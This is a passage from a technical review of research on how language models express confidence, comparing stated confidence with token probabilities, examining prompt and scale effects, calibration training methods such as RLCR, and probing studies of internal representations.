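where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones are above the cut-off, meta-d′ is $0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09$. It is 0 when the two shares are equal. Dividing by d′, which is meant to measure skill at the task itself, gives an efficiency ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the stated confidence captures all the information the model has about its answers.

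GPT-5.2's ratio was 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.90 on 0 to 10, 0.95 on 0 to 20, 0.91 on 0 to 50 and 0.92 on 0 to 100. All seven models in this part of the experiment did better on 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. The differences are small, however, and the fixed cut-off may have hurt the short scales, because only one number lies above 90% of the maximum on the shortest two, compared with two on the 0–20 scale and ten on the 0–100 scale. It is also unclear how well the ratio corrects for skill, because the formula for d′ uses stated confidence. The experiment is stronger evidence that the choice of scale affects the results than that 0 to 20 is the best scale.

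Changing the ends of the scale had a clearer effect. When the lowest permitted number was 60, models still wrote numbers near the top. On that scale, a 90 means $(90 - 60)/40 = 0.75$, so a model that writes 90 out of habit states a different confidence even though its knowledge has not changed. Models also still preferred round numbers on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73.

Averaging the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, gives a finer score. In the Canberra example, the weighted average of 95, 90 and 80 is 90.5. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that this average beat the printed number by 2.3 points on a measure of accuracy after discarding the least confident answers. However, it requires token probabilities, and the main practical advantage of stated confidence is that it doesn't.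 The same study found that ties can distort comparisons between methods. Sampling agreement went from best to worst after a change in how the accuracy curve fills the gaps between tied scores.

### Changing the request

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a prompt changes a model's stated confidence. The models answered free-form factual questions, then stated their confidence in reply to a second prompt. For each question, the researchers took the standard deviation of the stated confidence across prompts that had produced equivalent answers. They define robustness as 1 minus the average of these standard deviations, so a score of 1 means the confidence never changed across those prompts.

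Robustness was 0.986 across ten wordings of the request for an answer, which means a typical spread of 1.4 percentage points. Across seven wordings of the request for confidence, it was 0.913, a typical spread of 8.7 points. The small spread across answer requests is unsurprising, because equivalent answers led to almost identical confidence prompts.

The seven confidence prompts were:

- three requests for a probability, on scales of 0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10
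- one request for "confidence" and one for "certainty"
- a list of 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain"
- the same phrases as lettered options

Changing the scale or the noun usually produced scores that correlated closely with the model's original ones. Switching to phrases weakened the correlation more, especially when models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had to choose a lettered phrase.

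Some of this spread comes from converting phrases into numbers. "Almost Certain" counts as 0.95, so a model can state 100% in digits but at most 95% in words. A model that always chose the maximum would give 1.00 on the five prompts that ask for digits and 0.95 on the two that ask for words. The standard deviation would be 0.023, about a quarter of the 0.087 that Xia and colleagues measured.

As with option order, stated confidence can be stable without being accurate. The average also hides some severe failures. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave equivalent answers to all ten answer prompts but stated a confidence of 1 after five of them and 0 after the other five.

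### Whether the number depends on the answer

If a model answers "Canberra" in one run and "Sydney" in another, its stated confidence should differ, because both can't be right. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested whether it does in *ADVICE*, using Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled 30 answers to each question and, after each answer, read the model's probability for every possible confidence score. They compared these distributions in pairs using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

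Most of the values were close to zero, and many pairs fell below 0.1, the threshold under which the researchers treat them as similar. The models therefore stated nearly the same confidence whichever answer came before it. Explicitly telling the models to consider the answer hardly helped. On MMLU, Gemma's ECE stayed at 0.210 and its AUROC rose only from 0.501 to 0.504.

But sampled answers often mean the same thing, and equivalent answers should get the same confidence. Xia and colleagues accounted for this by grouping ten sampled answers by meaning. Their sensitivity score is the average difference in confidence between answers from the largest and smallest groups, minus the average difference within the largest group. Depending on the dataset, the score was 0.03 to 0.08 for stated confidence and 0.18 to 0.28 for P(True), so the answers differed enough for another method to give them different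 confidence scores.

The sensitivity of stated confidence was almost the same when both answers were right or both were wrong (0.084) as when only one was right (0.089). The sensitivity of P(True) rose from 0.231 in the first case to 0.347 in the second.

Seo and colleagues conclude that this independence from the answer is a main cause of overconfidence, but a simulation by Xia and colleagues suggests a narrower conclusion. Xia and colleagues gave each simulated question a difficulty, generated ten answers that were right or wrong accordingly, and scored every answer by the question's difficulty alone. That score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although its sensitivity was 0. A score that ignores the answer can therefore be well calibrated and separate easy questions from hard ones, but it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Something more, such as the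 habit of writing 95 or 100, is needed to explain why stated confidence is also too high on average.

### Reasoning before stating confidence

A model that reasons in writing has more evidence to draw on when it judges its answer. Yoon and colleagues (2025) designed a prompt to use this evidence, asking the model to work out an answer, evaluate its own thinking, and then choose one of ten confidence classes. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reproduces the prompt. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) cites Yoon and colleagues, among others, as evidence that models give more precise confidence on difficult tasks when they reason first. Michael and colleagues similarly found that the confidence of reasoning models followed difficulty more closely than that of chat models.

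Xia and colleagues found mixed results on short factual questions. The table compares the stated confidence of instruction-trained models with that of reasoning models.

| Dataset | ECE, instruction | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, instruction | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| SciQ | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
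| PopQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The reasoning models ranked their answers better on all four datasets, but they had a higher ECE, and their confidence was no more sensitive to the answer than the other models'. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the groups contain different models. The reasoning group has two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, while the other group has nine, with up to 123 billion. Smaller models tend to know fewer facts, which could explain the higher ECE.

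Reasoning models still tend to give high numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies gave a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was mostly high even for wrong answers.

### Training a model to state better numbers

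Training can make stated confidence more accurate, and by much more than rewording the prompt can. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3 8B from 0.383 to 0.049, mainly by moving many wrong answers from high to low confidence.

Seo and colleagues trained models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same TriviaQA question. The training separated the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers, raised the right answer's score above the wrong one's, and made the two average scores sum to 1. The table shows the results before and after training.

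| Model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU ECE | MMLU AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 → 0.104 | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.269 → 0.086 | 0.51 → 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.328 → 0.145 | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.353 → 0.287 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.219 → 0.062 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.210 → 0.056 | 0.50 → 0.66 |

The gains carried over to MMLU, which wasn't used in training. But they don't show that contrasting answers is essential, since ConfTuner, which trains the stated score to match correctness, gave Gemma a higher AUROC on both datasets (0.83 and 0.76).

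Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence along with right answers. In a method named RLCR, the reward for a reply is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average penalty is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, which is lowest when the model states $c = p$.

However, the model can only learn from numbers it writes. Wang and colleagues show that the pressure to write a number more often is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.30 in the other 1%. The average penalty is 0.63 for stating 0.95 and 0.21 for stating 0.30, so 0.30 is better. But the pressure towards 0.30 is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model wrote both numbers equally often.

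They followed three such methods, RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, during training. ECE fell from 23.8–25.8% to 7.8–14.2%, but AUROC also fell, from 70.8–73.5% to 64.1–68.0%. They conclude that the models reduced their average error by shifting between a few numbers they used often, without learning which answers were wrong. Their results on separate tests, which the next table gives for Qwen3-8B, do not show the same drop in AUROC.

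| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.73 | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.81 | 0.241 | 0.67 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.78 | 0.324 | 0.68 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.68 | 0.480 | 0.62 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
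| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

RLCR, CoCA and DCPO all ranked answers better than the untrained model on both groups of tests. One possible reason for the conflict is that these methods discard problems a model solves in all or none of its attempts. If the training curves cover only the remaining problems, they leave out much of the difference between easy and hard questions, which the models may have learned to recognize.

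Some other methods in the table did worsen ranking. C3RL lowered AUROC on both groups of tests. CalibSFT, the researchers' own supervised method, nearly halved ECE outside mathematics but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, found the same trade-off in methods whose scores cluster near the average accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state confidence both before and after reasoning, had the lowest ECE on all four benchmarks with a 7B model, but its AUROC was best or tied for best on only two.

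CalibSFT works best as preparation for reinforcement learning. Its training target for each answer is the average of the answer's own correctness and the model's success rate on that question. If the model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, a right answer gets a target of 0.80 and a wrong one gets 0.30. The training set contains the same number of examples for each target, so the model starts reinforcement learning already tending to use the whole confidence scale.

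*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns that better answers alone can lower ECE during training too. Rewarding only correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics from 59.3% to 64.2% and lowered its ECE by 2.8 points. If all of the error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence rose from about 94% to 96%. The paper suggests also reporting the error from only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. That measure separates overconfidence from underconfidence, but it still falls when accuracy rises.

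The choice between numbers and words still matters after training. Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of RLCR to state confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", as a digit from 0 to 9, or as a probability. In mathematics, AUROC was 0.74 for words, 0.79 for digits and 0.82 for probabilities. Outside mathematics, words had the lowest ECE, at 0.241 compared with 0.328 for probabilities. But "high" counted as only 0.75, so words could not express the extreme overconfidence that numbers allowed.

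## Comparing token probability and stated confidence on the same answers

Published comparisons of token probability and stated confidence reach different conclusions. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) favored token probability in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence. But these studies measured different things. According to Kim and Kang, Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they estimated an answer's probability from how often it appeared in ten samples. Ni and colleagues used token probabilities, but their prompt also asked the model how sure it was.

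Kim and Kang examined 12 such studies, which used 15 methods to get a token or sampling score. For 11 methods, the papers state what text preceded the answer. Six of those methods used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and the other five used one that did. Kim and Kang found the studies through a targeted search, so the counts show that practice varies but not how common each choice is.

### A comparison that depends on a cut-off

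Ni and colleagues asked models for an answer of one or a few words, followed by "certain" or "uncertain". They calculated the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under the same prompt. They converted this score into a verdict of certain or uncertain using the cut-off that worked best for each model and dataset on 20% of the questions. They measured alignment as the share of the remaining questions where the verdict matched the outcome (certain and right, or uncertain and wrong).

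The test questions were Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and pairs of questions about celebrities' families. The "parent" questions ask for a celebrity's mother or father. The "child" questions name the parent, who is usually less famous, and ask for a child. We added the last column, which gives the alignment from always answering "certain" or always answering "uncertain", whichever is higher.

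| Model and questions | Accuracy | Stated verdict | Token score with cut-off | Constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 30% | 45% | 73% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 30% | 63% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Natural Questions | 40% | 52% | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Natural Questions | 42% | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, parent | 55% | 64% | 68% | 55% |
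| GPT-3.5 Turbo, parent | 58% | 62% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, child | 15% | 72% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, child | 13% | 68% | 88% | 87% |

The token score achieves better alignment than stated confidence in every row, but its cut-off gives it an advantage, because the cut-off is chosen on questions with known answers and so reflects how often the model is right. For Llama 2, calling every answer uncertain would have achieved nearly the same alignment. Ni and colleagues also conclude that models judge their knowledge better on less common questions. On the child questions, though, the token score barely beats giving every answer the same verdict, so most of that improvement comes from low accuracy. The parent questions are better evidence that token probabilities carry information about correctness.

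The two measures are closer when compared without a cut-off. The token score had the higher rank correlation with correctness in six of the eight rows. Although it had only two levels, stated confidence did better for Mistral 7B (0.28 against 0.23) and for GPT-3.5 Instruct on the child questions (0.44 against 0.41).

### The same answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang tested whether the text before an answer can change the winner. They used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU), which makes 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. Each model gave a short free-form answer and a probability in the same reply. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and read the token score in three contexts. The token score is the length-normalized probability of the answer. For the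 answer "Canberra", the contexts look like this:

| Context | Prompt | Start of the reply, before "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:" | Nothing |
| Answer slot | "Question: What is the capital of Australia?" | "Answer:" |
| Guess slot | A request for a short guess "and the probability that it is correct", then the question | "Guess:" |

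The models had produced their answers in the Guess slot. These are the averages over the 20 settings:

| Score | Mean | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, Answer slot | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, Guess slot | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The average ECE of the token score is almost the same after the bare question and in the Guess slot, but the errors are mostly in opposite directions. The mean token score was below accuracy in 18 settings after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 settings in the Guess slot.

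The change of context had a large effect in individual settings. The gap is the ECE of stated confidence minus the ECE of the token score, so a positive gap favours the token score. Moving from the bare question to the Guess slot changed the gap by 0.287 on average, about as much as the gap's average size (0.304). The better method changed in 8 of the 20 settings, and in all 8 the 95% intervals supported a different method in each context.

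A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time, always states a confidence of 0.85, and has a token score of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 in the Guess slot. If $a$ lies between 0.15 and 0.73, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{bare}} = (0.85 - a) - (a - 0.15) = 1 - 2a, \qquad \text{gap}_{\text{Guess}} = (0.85 - a) - (0.73 - a) = 0.12$$

After the bare question, the token score does better than stated confidence when accuracy is below 50% and worse when it is above. In the Guess slot, the token score does better by the same small margin at any accuracy in that range. The actual average gap in the Guess slot was 0.126.

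Rescaling can't explain the AUROC results, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The prompt must have changed how some answers ranked against others for AUROC to rise from 0.568 to 0.757. The token score ranked answers better in the Guess slot than after the bare question in all 20 settings. On average, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the token score after the bare question, but a lower one in the Guess slot. The method with the higher AUROC again changed in 8 settings with support from the intervals, and in 5 more by the point estimates alone.

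The shift was at least as large in four bigger chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In the base versions of the five models, it was about half as large when measured by ECE, and the token score's AUROC rose in only 9 of their 20 settings. However, three of the base models failed to follow the requested format so often that most of their answers had to be left out.

The experiment didn't cover closed models, long answers or reasoning before the answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared token probability and stated confidence with reasoning on and off, in classification tasks such as detecting unsafe text and hallucinations. With false alarms limited to 1%, stated confidence detected 10% of the real cases without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and token probability detected more.

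### Which part of the prompt matters

The Guess slot differs from the other contexts in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the parts of its prompt one at a time. They combined each version with both markers at the start of the reply.

| Prompt | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean token score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.582 |
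| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.732 |

The instruction to give only a short guess made the most difference. A likely reason is that a chat model given only a question may answer in a full sentence. The probability of "Canberra" as the first word then depends partly on how likely the model is to open with a bare name. That likelihood can vary from question to question and disturb the ranking. Kim and Kang did not test this explanation.

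The request for a probability hardly changed the ranking after "Guess:", although it raised the scores. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that asking for confidence had little effect on token probabilities. Removing the request from the chat models' prompts did not significantly change any of the measures tested. Describing a token score's prompt only as "without a confidence request" is therefore not enough. The question alone and the short-guess instruction both fit that description, but with "Answer:" before the answer, the better method differed between them in 4 settings by ECE and 3 by AUROC.

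An answer also gets a higher token score in the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question, using the short-guess instruction. The original answers scored 0.187 higher than the second set in the Guess slot, but the two sets differed by only 0.008 after the bare question. This is partly a selection effect, because the original answers were generated by picking the most likely token at each step in the Guess slot. But selection doesn't explain the better ranking in that slot. For the second set, AUROC still rose from 0.573 after the bare question to 0.730 in the Guess slot, and it was highest, at 0.775, under the instruction that had produced those answers.

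### Grading rules and lettered options

Kim and Kang normally marked an answer as right if it contained an accepted answer or was contained in one. They also scored the answers by exact match, leaving out TruthfulQA because almost no answers passed, and average accuracy fell by 0.106. The ECE gap moved by 0.181 in favour of the token score after the bare question, but by only 0.005 in the Guess slot. The simplified case above predicts similar changes. If $a$ falls by 0.106, $1 - 2a$ rises by 0.212, while the gap in the Guess slot doesn't depend on $a$.

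A repeat of the experiment on SciQ and MMLU used four lettered options. This change never altered which method had the better AUROC, and it shifted the AUROC gap between the methods by only 0.043 on average. The ECE gap shifted by 0.057 or less for four of the models, but by 0.343 and 0.148 on the two datasets for Qwen3.5-9B.

A clear instruction about the form of the reply, rather than the options, may account for most of this stability. The simpler prompt in this version already told the model to reply with one letter, so the fairest comparison is with the free-form prompt that asked only for a short guess. Moving from that prompt to the Guess slot shifted the AUROC gap by 0.050, almost the same amount as in this version.

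### When the researcher supplies the answer

To see what affects stated confidence, Kim and Kang put an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. They didn't tell the model where the answer came from.

On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted spellings, confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's main form of a right answer than for the first listed alternative, and the whole difference came from questions where the two strings differed. The main form also matched 77% of the models' own right answers, compared with 18% for the alternative.

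Correctness affected stated confidence less than spelling did. A right answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. It got more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. Counting ties as one half, stated confidence ranked the right answer higher in 55% of pairs. Its AUROC across different questions was 0.702, so much of its success seems to come from separating easy questions from hard ones, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. The same-question comparison is demanding because it includes only questions that another model got wrong.

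When a model had answered a question wrongly, it assigned its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. But confidence averaged only 0.183 for the correct answer to a different question, such as a person's name where a city was needed.

### Two readings of one internal state?

Token probability and stated confidence don't agree closely on the same answers, which suggests they may not measure the same internal confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared them on eight classification tasks with 30 models and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. Ni and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.38.

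A low correlation doesn't rule out a common source, because stated confidence is a coarse measure, which Zhang and colleagues call a lossy channel. If a model writes 9 or 10 out of 10 for nearly every answer, many different internal states produce the same number.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that models' stated confidence in numbers barely agreed with their stated confidence in words. They asked five Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five phrases, and for a decision to answer or pass. The rank correlation between numbers and phrases was 0.126. If both measured the same underlying state equally well, with independent errors, each would correlate with that state at about $\sqrt{0.126} = 0.35$. Even a token-probability score that measured this state perfectly would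 then correlate with the stated number at only about 0.35. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

Kumaran and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 27B for a common source of its option probabilities and stated confidence. Linear probes on the model's internal state just before it answered a multiple-choice question predicted 58% of the variance in the probabilities and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The two scores shared only about 12% of their variance, and the researchers describe both as lossy readouts of a richer representation. That would fit their finding that each score adds information beyond the other about when a model declines to answer.

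Their figures also suggest how much the two readings overlap. Once the probes had used the internal state, neither score helped to predict the other, so whatever the scores have in common must come through that state. The correlation between the two predicted parts is then roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.12}}{\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.39}} \approx 0.73$$

The estimate would be 1 if token probability and stated confidence both reflected a single quantity, and 0 if they reflected two unrelated ones. This estimate suggests that the model uses largely the same information for both scores, but in different ways.

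With free-form answers, the two scores also seem to form at different times. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, steered Gemma's internal state at several points and found a strong effect on stated confidence at the line break just after the answer, but none just before the answer. When they copied the state at that line break from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence, stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The state after the answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 10% for several measures of token probability combined. Stated confidence therefore seems to include an assessment made after the answer is finished, too late to affect the token probabilities that produced it.

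Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models represent accuracy and stated confidence separately. In Qwen2.5 7B, the directions that best predicted the two were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they found the directions with two different prompts, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still make correlated predictions.

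### What a report of model confidence must specify

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist. The table pairs each item with a result from their experiments that shows why it matters.

| What to report | What happened when it varied |
|---|---|
| The prompt and decoding that produced the answer | In the Guess slot, answers produced there scored 0.187 higher than answers from another prompt |
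| Which text was scored | Scoring the dataset's reference answer in the Guess slot lowered the mean token score from 0.732 to 0.273 |
| The full text before the scored answer, including the chat template | The ECE gap shifted by 0.287 |
| How token probabilities were combined | Using only the first token shifted the ECE gap by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| The grading rule and answer format | Exact matching shifted the ECE gap by up to 0.181 |
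| A ranking measure as well as ECE | Two contexts had the same average ECE, but AUROCs of 0.568 and 0.757 |
| How ECE was estimated | The ECE gap shifted by at most 0.027 |
| Intervals for the gap | They supported only 8 of the 13 apparent AUROC flips |
| The source and exact wording of any supplied answer | A more usual spelling added 0.114 to stated confidence |

Ghosh and colleagues give another reason to report more than ECE. On 842 questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 after they converted its phrases to probabilities, and sampling agreement had an ECE of 0.068. But agreement had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The Brier score splits into three parts:

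$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + a(1 - a)$$

Reliability is a squared calibration error, and resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin is from the overall accuracy $a$. Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032), which outweighed its larger calibration error. The models were right 28% of the time, and the converted confidence scores mostly stayed close to that rate, so these scores had a low ECE even though they separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

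No context gives a neutral token score, so Kim and Kang recommend choosing the context to suit the purpose. If a model's score is used to decide whether to show its own answer, the score should come from the prompt that produced the answer. A cut-off or correction chosen in one context shouldn't be reused in another. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction in one context and applied it to the same answers in the other, the Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse on average than with a correction fitted in the context where it was applied.
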